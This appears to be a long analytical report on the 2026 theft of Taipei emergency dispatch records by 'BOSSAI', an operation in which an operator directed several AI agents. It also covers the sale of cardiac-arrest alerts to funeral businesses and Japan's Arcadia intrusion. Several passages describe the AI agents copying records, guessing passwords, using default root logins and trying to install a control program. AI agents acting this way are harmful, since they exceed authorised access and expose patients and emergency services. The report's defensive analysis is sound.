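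The case for special protection is much stronger for the ECGs on the patient platform. A lawyer could still question whether ambulance technicians count as medical personnel, because they hold certificates under the emergency medical law rather than professional licences like those of doctors and nurses. That objection would probably fail for a recording that a hospital doctor used in treatment. It is less clear whether video qualifies. Footage of a crew treating a patient looks like medical data, but footage of the same patient sitting silently on the way to hospital may be only ordinary personal data.

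Whoever copied the records could face up to five years in prison under Article 41 for unlawful collection, whether the data are classed as ordinary or specially protected. In both cases prosecutors must show that the person intended to gain unlawfully or to damage someone's interests, and that the act was capable of harming others. The defence could argue that records without names cannot harm anyone, and prosecutors would then have to show the court how someone could identify a patient from a time and a street.

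## The sale of cardiac-arrest data to funeral businesses, and whether Taipei's records were part of it

A funeral business can act without a patient's name if it knows that somebody is probably dying, where they are, and that the call came in a few minutes ago. Taiwanese investigators have twice accused hackers of selling this information from 119 systems, in Kaohsiung in 2025 and in Taoyuan in 2026. They have not publicly named Taipei's system as a source in either case, so whether anyone sold the Taipei records has to be inferred.

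### Why a cardiac-arrest call has a price

In an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest, or OHCA, a person's heart stops before they reach hospital. Most of these patients die. In the first eight months of 2025, about three in five of those in Taipei had not regained a pulse within two hours of reaching hospital, and some of the others will have died later. Few other types of 119 call are nearly as likely to end in a death.

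These deaths are also sudden. The family of someone who has spent a month in a hospice has often already chosen a funeral director, but after a cardiac arrest at home, relatives may need someone to move the body that same day and have nobody in mind. A business already at the door can offer a van, and once it has the body, the family would find it troublesome to switch to a competitor. The title of 張's article on the Taoyuan case calls this 搶大體, or "grabbing the body".

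The case type makes the data usable. Cardiac arrests made up about one in 73 of Taipei's ambulance runs in those eight months. A buyer who received every run without its type would spend most of the day following up on cases like broken hips and fainting, while one who could filter by type would get about five alerts a day for the whole city. The alerts also lose their value quickly, because most families will have hired somebody by the next morning, and a month-old record is worth nothing to this trade.

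The price should also depend on who else is buying. If four businesses in one city receive the same alert, they race each other and mostly lose the advantage. A seller would therefore do better to find customers in several cities than to add more in the same one.

### The Kaohsiung case

Kaohsiung prosecutors made the earlier case public on 1 July 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Hacker detained for selling emergency response data to funeral firms* (2025). The alleged hacker was a 30-year-old former private ambulance driver surnamed Pan. His interception of live cases showed that dispatch records can be copied in real time.

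Pan seems to have had customers before he broke into the Interior Ministry's dispatch system. Investigators told the Taipei Times that funeral businesses commissioned him to study the system in 2021, and that he began breaking into it in 2022. He set up a demonstration server that could retrieve call times, locations and the crews sent, and later extended it to live cases from 21 counties and cities. He then delivered the data through his own cloud platform, using a mobile phone as the server.

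Four funeral businesses allegedly used the service, with staff watching the feed around the clock for cardiac arrests and serious injuries. According to prosecutors, they looked up each location on Google Maps, checked the scene on a website that streamed surveillance footage, and sent someone out. Investigators estimated that each business gained five to ten additional funerals a month, or 20 to 40 for the four together. The estimate is rough because nobody can know which families would have chosen the same business anyway.

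The data was cheap compared with the income it brought in. The Taipei Times reported that the businesses paid Pan monthly fees of several thousand to tens of thousands of Taiwan dollars. A business that paid NT$50,000 a month and won five extra funerals would have paid NT$10,000 in fees for each, and one that paid NT$5,000 and won ten would have paid NT$500. A funeral in Taiwan commonly costs a family well over NT$100,000. The paper had reported a day earlier that the same range was Pan's total monthly earnings, which would make the data cheaper still.

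The length of the scheme is less certain than the headlines suggested. The usual figure is "more than four years", which the Investigation Bureau's press release *調查局偵破殯葬業者夥同駭客長期竊取消防局救護即時資訊案* (2025) also gives for Pan's involvement. But investigators searched his home on 28 March 2025, so if he began hacking in 2022, he had access for at most three years and three months. The longer figure is correct only if it includes the time he spent studying the system for his clients.

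The bureau began its inquiry after a tip-off in August 2024. After Pan's arrest, it carried out further searches on 13 and 24 June 2025 and questioned a broker, two computer engineers and people from the four businesses. According to the bureau's press release, all of them confessed, as Pan had. The funeral operators were released on bail of NT$30,000 (about US$1,000) to NT$500,000.

The Taipei Times at first reported that prosecutors had indicted Pan and others. This was probably wrong, because its report the next day described suspects still under investigation, and the bureau's account also ends with detention and bail. A court had ordered Pan's detention after the search in March, three months before the announcement. Taiwanese law allows two months of detention before indictment, and a court can extend this once by another two months. Prosecutors therefore had until about the end of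 July 2025 to indict Pan or release him. The accounts from that summer end before then and report no verdict.

Even without a verdict, the Kaohsiung case is good evidence that the trade exists, because the alleged seller and buyers confessed. The Taoyuan case suggests that arresting a seller does not end the demand, since the attacks allegedly began in April 2026, about a year after Pan went into custody.

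### The Taoyuan case

The Taoyuan case began with a quarrel between a funeral operator surnamed Su and a bereaved family. Police came to the scene on 2 September 2026, searched Su and, according to 詹, arrested him over a vaping cartridge containing etomidate, an anaesthetic also used in Taiwan as an illegal drug. At that point nobody had accused him of anything involving computers.

The police then looked into his business. 報新聞 reports that Su allegedly used the name of a funeral company he had never legally registered. He is accused of telling bereaved families that a public body had assigned him to help with the funeral, charging them high fees and then not doing the work. Police referred him to prosecutors, and the joint inquiry began into how he learned of deaths so fast.

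The investigators concluded that Su had two sources. He had allegedly worked with three men, surnamed Chang, Lin and Li, who broke into the systems of the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan's fire department and took the time, place and type of each emergency. He had also allegedly bought radio equipment set to the fire service's channels from a second-hand dealer surnamed Yang, and listened to crews being sent out.

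It is unclear why Su would want both the radio and the stolen data. The radio may have filled gaps in the data. A call-taker can enter a case only as a possible cardiac arrest, while a crew on the radio may say that the patient has no pulse or name the hospital they are heading for. Or the stolen data may have arrived late or unreliably. A radio is also much simpler to use than a set of AI agents and would have been enough for many of the emergencies near him. The investigators have not said which source led him to any particular family, including the one he argued with in September.

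In November, officers searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan, arrested four men and brought in two witnesses. They seized phones, computers, a tablet, communications equipment and notebooks. The table shows where the case stood on 16 November, with ages from the police account.

| Person | Alleged part | Position on 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Su | Unregistered funeral operator who used the data | Caught on 2 September; in detention according to 詹 |
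| Chang, 36 | Hacker | In detention, barred from outside contact |
| Lin, 35 | Hacker | In detention, barred from outside contact |
| Li, 38 | Hacker | Released by the prosecutor on bail of NT$137,000 |
| Yang, 54 | Seller of the radio equipment | Court refused the prosecutors' request to detain him |

The police referred the case to prosecutors on suspicion of offences under the Telecommunications Act, the Criminal Code's chapter on computer misuse and the Personal Data Protection Act. The accounts don't specify who is suspected of which offence. Presumably the telecommunications offence relates to the radios and the computer offence relates to the three alleged hackers. Su's alleged deception of families is part of the fraud case that began in September.

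### Where the accounts differ

Most of the numbers in the press coverage are consistent, although they look contradictory. The bureau counted three hackers, and the police counted four arrests because they included Yang. Including Su, five people are accused.

The number in detention is harder to reconcile. 詹 lists Su, Chang and Lin, while 報新聞 and 三立新聞網 list only Chang and Lin. The confusion may come from a statement by the prosecutors' spokesperson, which could mean either that prosecutors asked the court to detain three of the four men arrested in November or that the court agreed to detain three. In the police account, the court approved detention for Chang and Lin but refused it for Yang, which supports the first reading. 詹 may have added Su to reach three, or Su may have been in custody separately over the fraud. The police account is probably the safer guide to the November arrests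 because it came out late that evening, several hours after the other two, and covers each of the four men individually.

The bureau was describing searches of the homes of the three hackers and people connected with them, so the 10 November search that only the police mention may have been Yang's, which would explain the conflicting dates. Translation introduced a smaller error. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) refers to searches at eight addresses, but the Chinese account in 張 refers to eight teams, and one team can search several addresses.

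It is also unclear how many customers there were. English summaries refer to funeral "companies" or "businesses", but the Chinese term in the bureau's statement, 殯葬業者, can mean one operator or many. Su is the only alleged buyer anyone has identified. 詹's account could be read to mean that he passed the information on to others in the trade. In Kaohsiung, by contrast, investigators identified four businesses and the people who ran them. If Su was the only customer in Taoyuan, the alleged trade there was much smaller than the coverage suggests, and there is less reason to think the hackers also had a buyer in Taipei.

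No indictment had been reported when Radar Digital summarised the case on 17 November. It noted that the court measures so far were precautionary and were not convictions.

### What happened to bereaved families

Families can be harmed before anyone has died. In the Kaohsiung case, some funeral staff reportedly reached the scene before the ambulance and handed out business cards. Some patients regain a pulse, so staff who arrive that early may be offering a funeral to the family of someone who will survive.

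The families behind the 20 to 40 extra funerals a month made a large purchase when they were poorly placed to compare prices, from a business that had paid for information about their relative's collapse. Some people in the trade might reply that a family needs a funeral director anyway, and that a business which arrives quickly and does its job harms only its competitors. This is a fair point about some of the funerals. Many of the families may have received an ordinary funeral at an ordinary price, but they couldn't object to a practice they didn't know about.

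Su's alleged method was much worse, and the stolen data may have made it more convincing. A family that has just called 119 has no reason to think a private business knows about the call. If a man arrives at their home soon afterwards and claims the authorities sent him, his knowledge of the death seems to confirm his story, so the family has little reason to ask for his registration or compare other funeral businesses.

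Taoyuan's civil affairs bureau, which oversees funeral businesses, told 詹 that one warning sign is being asked to apply for public funeral facilities as if the relatives were arranging the funeral themselves, which lawful operators do not ask. An unregistered operator presumably asks because he cannot apply in his own name. The bureau also told families they could look up legal operators on the city funeral management office's website.

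Nobody has published a count of the families affected in Taoyuan. The case became known because one family argued with Su in public. Other families may have paid him and blamed only a bad funeral company, without knowing that anyone had stolen information about their relative.

### Whether it was the same BOSSAI

The Taoyuan case is relevant to Taipei's records only if the bureau's BOSSAI is the one Acronis described. The shared name is the obvious evidence that it is, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the bureau got the name. If investigators found it on the suspects' computers, the two are almost certainly the same, because separate inquiries would have turned up the same unusual name. But Acronis had published the name eight days before the bureau's first search, so investigators may have borrowed it because the methods looked alike. The match would then show only that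 the bureau believed the two were the same.

The name BOSSAI may have come from the suspects. 三立新聞網 reported that the hackers called themselves "bossjy", and people who use that name could easily have called their system BOSSAI. It would be a strange coincidence if Acronis had found the same "boss" on the server of someone unconnected with them.

The Hualien link is some evidence that the three alleged hackers were connected to Acronis's operator, because the county has only a little over 1% of Taiwan's population. If they had nothing to do with the operator and lived in places chosen at random, the chance that at least one lived in Hualien would be about 4%. If the eight search teams went to eight unrelated people's homes, the chance would be about 10%. The targets also overlap, because the National Fire Agency, whose login portal the agents attacked, is one of the two bodies in the Taoyuan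 case. In both accounts, the attackers ran several AI agents from rented servers.

The bureau's count of three alleged hackers does not rule out the single operator Acronis described. In Kaohsiung, one man wrote the programs and ran the servers, but a broker and two engineers were also involved, and the funeral businesses' staff watched the feed. Someone who had found only Pan's server would probably have reported a lone attacker.

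The same system was very probably involved in both cases, but as Radar Digital points out, that doesn't prove that all three suspects took part in everything Acronis found.

### Whether case records can be real-time data

Investigators in the Taoyuan case refer to "real-time" dispatch data. The term describes how soon after a call someone reads an entry, not what the entry contains, so Taipei's case records could be the same kind of data. Police say the Taoyuan data consisted of the time, place and type of each call, and the Taipei records included all three.

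A script that repeatedly queries case records and passes on each new cardiac arrest works much like a live feed. Investigators attributed more than 30 million unauthorised connections a year to Pan's scheme, or almost one every second. If his program had gone through the 21 counties and cities in turn, it could have checked each one about every 22 seconds, a delay that a funeral business would hardly notice.

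Taipei's data could therefore have been sold this way, but the evidence from the operator's server suggests that it wasn't, at least not from there. Acronis's researchers watched the operation for 12 days, a period in which Taipei averages about 4,600 ambulance runs and 60 cardiac arrests. If the server had been collecting records of these as they happened, the researchers could have seen the files grow every few minutes. That would probably have been the most alarming finding in their report, and none of the press accounts mentions it.

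The copied records came from only seven of Taipei's 12 districts, which also suggests that they were not a complete feed, since a complete feed would include all 12 almost every day. Cardiac arrests alone could easily produce records from seven districts over two days, but Acronis would probably have noticed if every record had been of the same type.

These arguments apply only to the server that Acronis found. Pan delivered his data through a phone, and a group with several rented servers could have run its feed on a different server. The hackers may also have stopped the feed before Acronis began watching. Acronis wrote on 4 November that it had identified the campaign "in recent weeks", and the police had caught Su on 2 September. If Su was the main customer, the hackers had less reason to keep a feed running after he was caught.

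### Whether anyone bought Taipei's records

The best argument that Taipei's records were sold is that the suspects were allegedly already selling this kind of data. If they sold cardiac-arrest calls from Taoyuan and also held Taipei's dispatch records, they would have had good reason to offer those too. Taipei has about 150 cardiac arrests a month, and a funeral business there would not be competing with Su for the same families. Acronis also presumed a financial motive.

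The bureau's wording could also include Taipei. According to 張, it accused the suspects of attacking "central and local" fire authorities, and the coverage names only two. A prosecutor in Taoyuan would naturally begin with the local fire department and the national agency, so the absence of Taipei's name at this stage is weak evidence that its data was not involved.

The main reason to doubt a sale is distance. Su worked in and around Zhongli, more than 30 kilometres from central Taipei. By the time he arrived, the ambulance would usually have left and a local competitor might already be talking to the family. Taipei's calls would have been of little use to him, and nobody has identified a buyer in the capital. Acronis doesn't report one either, although its researchers had the operator's commands and the agents' conversations. A deal made by phone might not appear in those records, but regular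 deliveries to customers from that server probably would have left some trace.

The operator's other targets also weaken the argument from motive. The Hacker News reports that the agents selected 489 potential targets at 45 institutions in Thailand. Acronis adds phone directories, online shops and gambling sites to the list of victims and targets. A funeral director in Taiwan would have no use for Thai student records. Someone who was breaking into whatever he could find may have copied Taipei's records with no buyer in mind. The records might also have been a sample. Pan built a demonstration server before he offered his clients a full service, and another seller might collect a few records to show what he could get.

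The case for a Taipei sale depends on three uncertain claims, whose probabilities multiply. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the two BOSSAIs are the same and 85% sure that the bureau is right about the sales. If they then give even odds that Taipei's data was included, they should put the chance of a Taipei sale at about 40%. These percentages are only judgements, and the last is the least certain. Even odds are probably too high, given the distance, the lack of a known buyer and the lack of any sign of a feed on the server. It is reasonable to suspect that Taipei's records were sold, but it is more likely than not that the particular records Acronis found were never sold to a funeral business.

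Funeral businesses may still have received Taipei's emergency data by another route, before BOSSAI existed. Pan allegedly collected live cases from 21 of Taiwan's 22 counties and cities, which would include Taipei unless it was the one exception. It could well have been, since cities do not all use the same dispatch software and the accounts do not list the 21. Even if Taipei was included, the four businesses may have had no staff there to act on the alerts.

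### What evidence would settle it

The fire department's access logs would be the best place to start, because they should show which addresses requested dispatch records, how often and over what period. Investigators could compare the logs with the technical traces of the operation that Acronis published. A few requests on one afternoon would suggest a sample, while requests every few seconds for months would suggest a live feed, whether from the server that Acronis found or from another one.

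Logs alone would not prove a sale, because they don't show what happened to the data after it left the system. To prove one, investigators would need the suspects' phones and financial records. A message giving a Taipei address minutes after a 119 call, sent to someone who was paying for such alerts, would be close to conclusive. So would a buyer's records of the alerts, if they matched entries on the operator's server. The officers already have the suspects' phones and computers, so they may know whether Taipei's data was sold.

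Complaints from families in Taipei could help, but only if investigators checked them against the times of the requests. A funeral business can learn of a death from a radio, a hospital worker or someone inside the emergency services, and the Control Yuan had investigated leaks to the trade before this case. An uninvited visit after a death is therefore poor evidence of hacking, though twenty such visits, each within minutes of a request for the matching record, would be hard to explain any other way.

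An indictment would probably be the first public document to list the systems and buyers involved. Chang and Lin went into detention in mid-November, so prosecutors have until about mid-January 2027 to indict or release them, or until mid-March if a court extends their detention.

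## What the breach meant for the safety of the emergency service

A dispatch system's security can fail in three ways. Someone can read data they have no right to see (a loss of confidentiality), which can expose a patient. Someone can alter the data (a loss of integrity), which can send an ambulance to the wrong street. The system can also stop working (a loss of availability), which can leave a call-taker with no quick way to send an ambulance.

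The published evidence for Taipei shows only a loss of confidentiality. The Hacker News and Lagonsin describe agents that copied records, and neither mentions altered records, an outage, or a late or misdirected crew.

### Whether a delay could have gone unreported

An outage would have been hard to hide, because call-takers would have had to fall back on paper, telephones and radio. Everyone on shift would have noticed, and reporters would probably have heard of it the same day. Taipei sends out about 16 ambulances an hour and deals with about five cardiac arrests a day, so a one-hour outage would have had roughly a one in five chance of coinciding with a cardiac arrest.

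According to 張, the Investigation Bureau accused the hackers in the Taoyuan case of seriously harming official secrets, the public's privacy and the interests of bereaved families. It did not mention ambulance delays, though it would have had good reason to, since that would have been a much graver accusation.

Small alterations are harder to rule out. If someone changed one house number, the crew would lose a few minutes and probably blame the caller. The fire department could check for such changes by comparing its records with backups or call recordings, but nobody has reported doing so. Still, there is little reason to suspect tampering. An API that releases records does not necessarily let users change them, and someone hoping to sell the data would want the addresses to be right.

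### The claim that BOSSAI tried to paralyse emergency services

Some Taiwanese coverage made stronger claims than Acronis did. In *AI代理人資安威脅加劇 台灣緊急應變系統曾遭攻擊網鎖定* (2026), the business outlet 商傳媒 wrote that BOSSAI had used a "distributed" architecture to try to paralyse critical operations in Taiwan's emergency services. The article is a round-up of AI security news that credits the website Security Affairs, with two sentences on BOSSAI.

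Nothing Acronis documented looks like an attempt to disable the emergency service. The agents copied records, scanned systems, guessed passwords and tried to install a program for controlling a supplier's server. Acronis describes the campaign as espionage, presumably for money. The operator carried messages between the agents by hand, so the "distributed" architecture was less impressive than it sounds.

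None of the accounts mentions encryption, a ransom demand or a command to stop a service. Control of the supplier's server might have let the operator shut something down or encrypt a system for ransom, which gives the claim some support, but a data thief would want the same control. If the operator did plan to sell live emergency data, he needed 119 to keep working. The writer most likely took an attack on emergency services to mean an attempt to stop them.

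An accident was a more realistic danger. The operator had told error-prone agents to work without asking questions, and careless testing can overload a server or damage a database. Repeated password guesses can also lock staff out of their accounts. There is no report that any of this happened.

Someone could try to paralyse 119 without breaking into a system or using stolen records. In *AI時代119面臨新型攻擊 林智鴻籲加強執法 遏止惡意報案癱瘓救災*, 朱 (2026) reported a warning from Kaohsiung city councillor Lin Chih-hung (林智鴻) that machines could flood the line with calls. Kaohsiung's 119 centre received 2,902 malicious calls in 2025, and a single landline made 1,109 unnecessary calls in the first half of 2026, an average of only six a day. Automated diallers could make 1,109 calls in minutes and keep real callers from getting through.

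### Why the supplier's database could matter more than the copied records

The agents' access to a supplier of fire-dispatch technology was potentially more dangerous than the theft of Taipei's records. The records concern past emergencies in Taipei, whereas the supplier may serve several fire departments and its database may affect future emergencies.

The danger from the breach depends partly on whether the agents could write to the database or only read it. Someone with write access to a live dispatch database could change an address, mark an open case as closed or delete the list of available vehicles. Changing the table that assigns streets to stations could slow every response in a district without altering any individual case record.

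The Hacker News reports that the agents logged in with the default "root" credentials, but not whether they could change the records or only read them. Root is normally an administrator's account that can read, change and delete everything, so they could probably change the records unless an administrator had restricted the account. The database may have been a copy kept for testing, and it is not known how many departments the supplier serves or whether any of them used this database for live dispatch. If it held only test data, even full control of it would not have endangered anyone.

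The agents' scans of fire departments in five cities point to a related risk, that a flaw in a product used by several cities may expose all of them. The Kaohsiung case, in which Pan allegedly started from one contractor's machine, suggests how far an attack can spread from a single machine.

### The intrusion at Arcadia

A break-in at the Japanese supplier Arcadia in October 2026 did cause all three kinds of damage. Arcadia, based in Minoh, near Osaka, runs disaster-alert and fire-service systems for local governments. None of the accounts links the attack to BOSSAI. Arcadia's timeline, *不正アクセスの経過と当社の対処について* (2026), lists many events to the minute.

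The attacker began probing Arcadia's systems at 06:26 on 11 October. A flaw in a server for email attachments let him reach internal files, and just over ten hours later he obtained a configuration file containing a secret key that Arcadia's services used to log in to one another. With the key, he tried large numbers of account IDs and took internal information from the accounts he could open. Staff noticed at 23:40, when the load on a database became abnormal.

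They closed the route at 03:00 the next morning, but the attacker had left a backdoor. On 13 October the attacker used it to send 1,423,428 emails, most of them apparently phishing messages made to look like they came from credit-card companies. Arcadia then shut down two environments, one for disaster alerts and one for schools, for about 52 hours.

The table combines Arcadia's timeline with figures from *防災・消防関連サービスへの不正アクセス* (studio pahoo, 2026). The figures are upper limits on what may have leaked, and the same person can appear more than once.

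| Service | Use | Possible leak | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeeCAN RAIDEN and related services | Disaster alerts and other messages from local governments | About 3,136,000 email addresses, 105,000 phone numbers and 15,000 fax numbers | Two environments stopped; others stayed up |
| 119RAIDEN | Messages and calls for fire departments | About 97,000 email addresses, 17,000 phone numbers and 400 fax numbers | Kept running; one call went out 23 minutes late |
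| NET119 | Emergency calls from people who cannot easily speak or hear on the phone | 9,020 email addresses, with linked details such as names, home addresses and birth dates | Kept running |

Arcadia did not consider stopping NET119 or 119RAIDEN, according to セカヤサAIブログ's *アルカディア／SpeeCAN RAIDEN・NET119等事案の概要と評価* (2026), although it had found signs of intrusion in both. This was a reasonable choice for NET119, even though it left users' data at some further risk. A deaf person having a heart attack may have no other quick way to call an ambulance, and could die if the service were shut down.

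Its customers made similar choices. Kakamigahara, a city in central Japan, suspended emails to its firefighters but kept NET119 running. セカヤサAIブログ's *大崎地域広域行政事務組合消防本部／NET119・119RAIDEN事案の概要と評価* (2026) reports that the fire headquarters in Osaki, in the north-east, kept both fire services running and paused only new registrations for NET119. The data at risk there included the disabilities and blood types of 45 NET119 users. Disaster emails were less well protected from disruption. 三村's *防災情報 配信 サービスのSpeeCAN RAIDENへの不正アクセスによるサイバー攻撃のまとめ* (2026) lists effects on these emails in four cities, from Hakodate in the north to Shimonoseki in the south-west.

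### What Arcadia's case suggests about relying on suppliers

The repair itself caused some of the disruption to fire services. Arcadia changed its database password at 09:30 on 12 October, but some programs that needed the new password did not get it. One town's link for fire information failed, and so did outgoing phone calls, which staff did not restore until 13:58. An automatic-reply function stopped for the same reason, but staff discovered this only two days later, so it may have been down for as long as 58 hours. Arcadia doesn't say how many calls failed, and it mentions no harm to anyone in its timeline.

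岡田 (2026), in *「侵入経路塞いだが、バックドアから……」不正アクセス105時間の攻防、分単位で報告 防災メールのアルカディア*, also attributes these problems to the password change. Arcadia has since given each service its own password, which suggests that several had shared one. A fire department that depends on a supplier therefore needs to know what will stop working when the supplier changes a password in a hurry. Taiwan's fire services need to know this too, since they may have to change passwords and connections while crews are using them.

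The attacker's route into Arcadia also shows that an attack can start with read access alone. He read one file, which contained a key that gave him access to accounts. If a supplier's database in Taiwan held customers' passwords, it could be just as useful to an attacker who could read it but not change it.

Altered data took the longest to find. Although Arcadia's staff had been searching for damage since they detected the intrusion, they took almost three days to discover changes in the database behind one of the stopped environments, at 22:50 on 14 October. They corrected the changes by hand the next morning. A fire department that doesn't know anyone has been in its supplier's database could take much longer to find such changes.

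How far a break-in spreads depends on how the supplier separates its customers' data. Studio pahoo notes that giving each city its own database may not help if one maintenance account can open them all. It also warns against assuming that every notified city lost data, since a supplier may notify some only because it can't rule out a leak. Arcadia later explained how the attacker got in but not how it kept the cities' data separate.

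Osaki could hardly run a separate emergency service for 45 people, and a shared supplier can repair a flaw once for all its customers. Local systems have flaws too, and Taipei's records came from the city's own dispatch system. Not every fire department should therefore build its own systems, but a department that shares a supplier can still keep a way to receive calls and send crews that doesn't depend on that supplier. The Japanese accounts report no interruption to ordinary voice calls to the fire service, which is probably the main reason the incident was not more dangerous.

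Arcadia restored every service on 15 October but had to suspend its API links with other systems a week later, according to 三村 (2026) in *アルカディア、フィッシングメール 142万3,428通を不正送信 少なくとも86万9,575通は保有外の宛先、SpeeCAN RAIDENのAPI連携も停止*.

### Risks to crews and callers

Stolen records can also affect emergency care when the dispatch system works normally. The clearest risk is that outsiders turn up while a crew is working, as allegedly happened in the Kaohsiung and Taoyuan cases. They could interfere with treatment, for example by blocking a stretcher with a van in a narrow lane or distracting a paramedic with an argument in a small flat, but nobody has reported either. Nobody has reported outsiders arriving in Taipei because of the copied records.

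Su's alleged lie to bereaved families is some evidence of fraud that uses true details of an emergency, though he may have learned of the deaths from the radio rather than from stolen data. In *AI助駭客偷百萬個資 數發部：慎防精準詐騙* (2026), 台灣大紀元 reported that the Ministry of Digital Affairs had warned of targeted fraud, but the warning followed leaks from companies and online platforms.

Taipei's records would be harder to use for phone fraud because the copied fields reportedly include no names or telephone numbers. A caller claiming that a patient's hospital needs a deposit could not learn from them whom to call. Arcadia's attacker may have had both names and numbers, but he mostly emailed ordinary credit-card scams. At least 869,575 of the emails went to addresses that Arcadia did not hold, so at most 39% could have gone to people in its files. He seems to have valued the company's mail servers more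 than its user data.

Callers might withhold information because of the breach, but this is conjecture so far. Someone whose son has taken an overdose might say only that he has collapsed, for fear that the reason will leak. That could matter in Taipei, where call-takers use the caller's answers to give first-aid instructions. 三立新聞網 reports that the notification rate for suspected strokes has risen to 46.8% since the city introduced its digital guide, and such a guide works only if callers describe what they see. But most people watching a relative stop breathing will not be thinking about data security, and they have to give the address even if they distrust the system.

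A change in callers' behaviour would be hard to detect. Taipei's crews took about 224 people a month to hospital for behavioural or psychiatric emergencies in 2024. If one in ten of these calls were no longer made, or were described as something else, the monthly figure would fall by about 22, but it commonly varies by about 15 through chance. The fire department would need at least several months of figures to detect the drop, and even then it could not easily tell whether the breach was the cause.

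## How the authorities and fire services responded, and what the law required

Nearly all the published detail about the official response comes from Taoyuan. As of 5 December 2026, a month after Acronis published, no statement on BOSSAI was readily available from the Taipei City Fire Department, the Taipei city government, the National Fire Agency or the Ministry of Digital Affairs. One may still exist, for example in an answer to a city councillor or a reply to a single reporter.

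The lack of a statement is poor evidence that Taipei did nothing. An administrator can add a login page to an open platform in an afternoon without announcing it, and Taiwanese law keeps criminal investigations confidential before indictment. A department also has good reason not to describe a vulnerability it is still fixing.

| Body | Investigating | Repairing | Telling people affected | Accounting to the public |
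|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei fire department and city government | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public | No statement found |
| Taoyuan fire department | Received information about the case | One change made, others planned | No notice reported | Short statement, 16 November |
| Police, prosecutors and Investigation Bureau | Joint inquiry since September | Not their task | No notice reported | Announcements, 16 November |
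| National Fire Agency | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public | No statement found |
| Ministry of Digital Affairs | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public | No statement found |

### Investigating

The only official investigation on the public record is in Taoyuan. 報新聞 reports that a Taoyuan prosecutor directed it, and that the Zhongli police worked with the Investigation Bureau's cybersecurity unit and Taoyuan office. The investigators started with a local funeral operator and had no obvious reason to examine Taipei's system before Acronis published.

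Acronis's report listed indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers. From 4 November, Taipei's fire department could have searched its own logs for these traces without waiting for others.

Those logs should exist, because the department's own data-protection rules, *臺北市政府消防局個人資料保護管理要點* (2023), require its units to keep logs of how they collect, process and use personal data for at least five years, as far as the nature of their work calls for it. If the dispatch API kept such logs, every request from 2026 should still be in them. Access to the patient platform is harder to trace, because the department could have deleted logs from before late 2021 without breaking this rule. If the platform was already open in 2019, it may be impossible to find out who looked at it that year.

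The Hacker News questioned whether anyone had warned the victims or the authorities, and whether outsiders could still reach the exposed data. No answers have since come to light. Security researchers usually warn the owner of an open system before they publish, so Acronis probably did. But they also usually mention the warning in their report, and Acronis did not, which is a little worrying.

### What Taoyuan changed

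Taoyuan's fire department announced six measures, five of them in 張's account and the sixth in 詹's. It described only one as finished, a change to the security of the connections between its systems. The other five are planned or ongoing.

Connection rules determine which programs may request data from a system, how they prove their identity and which fields they receive. The department gave no details. Typical changes would be to accept requests only from listed addresses, give each partner its own key and stop sending fields the partner doesn't need.

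The department will also monitor its logs for abnormal logins and other unusual entries, such as a thousand requests at three in the morning. Monitoring can reveal an attack in progress but does not prevent one.

It plans to deploy endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that runs on individual computers and servers and raises an alarm when a machine behaves suspiciously, for example when a web server suddenly starts running system commands. Staff can then cut that machine off from the network.

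Blocking malicious addresses is the weakest of the six measures, because an attacker can get a new address within minutes by renting another server. In regular penetration tests, testers attack the department's systems with its permission and report the weaknesses they find.

Under the sixth measure, the department will regularly change its radio encryption settings so that a radio programmed with the old settings can no longer follow its traffic. This is a response to the second-hand radios in the Taoyuan case and would not have affected anything Acronis found in Taipei.

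The next table matches the other five measures with the flaws and attacks that Acronis reported.

| Flaw or attack | Measure most likely to have helped | Limits of the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Taipei's dispatch API gave records to the agents | Stricter connection rules | Log monitoring might have caught the copying after it began; to EDR, the server would have seemed to be working normally |
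| Taipei's patient platform had no login | Penetration test | Nobody can spot an abnormal login where there is no login |
| A supplier's database had a default password | Penetration test that included suppliers | A fire department's own monitoring rarely extends to a supplier's server |
| The agents tried to install a control program on that supplier's server | EDR on the server | Blocking addresses would have delayed the attempt at most |
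| An emergency management website sent its encryption key to visitors' browsers | Penetration test | Reading a page's code sets off no alarm |
| The agents guessed logins at the National Fire Agency's portal | Log monitoring, with blocked addresses | EDR would probably have seen only failed logins |

Penetration tests do best in this comparison, but their value depends on how often the department runs them and what they cover. If testers come once a year, a platform that somebody opens by mistake a week after the test can stay open for most of the year. The operator of BOSSAI used freely available penetration-testing software, in effect running such a test without permission. A fire department could run the same software against its own systems every week. It would get many false alarms, as the operator did, but its staff could check them far more easily than an outsider can.

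### Why Taipei should already have been better protected

Taiwan puts public bodies into security classes from A, the strictest, to E. The Control Yuan (監察院) found that Taipei's and New Taipei's fire departments were in class B and every other local fire department, including Taoyuan's, was in class C. Under the 2021 rules it examined, a class B body had to install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software within two years. It also needed an intrusion detection system, a firewall for core applications open to the outside, independent certification and two specialist staff. A class C body needed one specialist and none of the rest.

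If Taipei met these requirements on time, it already had the EDR software that Taoyuan now plans to install, and the software did not stop the agents from copying the dispatch records. EDR is useful against malicious programs but does little when an interface returns data as designed, so other departments should not expect it to prevent this kind of loss.

The Control Yuan (監察院) argued that all fire departments meet the conditions for class B because they run emergency systems for a whole region. Kaohsiung's department had put itself in class C under an exception that the Control Yuan thought it had misread. The National Fire Agency had given its own dispatch software the lowest protection rating. It reasoned that the software takes no emergency calls, that local departments run it and that it receives cases only after they close. The Control Yuan rejected this, pointing out that the agency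 had called the system urgent for central and local government when it applied for funding in 2017. It asked the agency to have the departments review their ratings.

New Taipei is the best example of a quick repair. On 25 January 2024, anti-corruption officers searched its fire department over leaks to funeral businesses. Prosecutors later accused ten of its staff of taking NT$1.54 million in bribes. Three days after the search, the department limited each ambulance tablet to its own station's cases. In February it introduced personal accounts, restricted the web version to selected office computers and stopped stations from looking up any case until three hours after it had closed. In May it began recording logins and searches automatically. An internal audit had reported shared passwords in 2021, so the department could have done most of this three years earlier.

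The three-hour delay has almost no drawbacks and makes the data much less useful to a funeral business. Taipei could apply the same delay to any part of its API used for statistics or administration. Hospitals and crews would still need live data, and the delay would do little for a patient who wants to keep an old emergency private.

### Reporting a breach inside government

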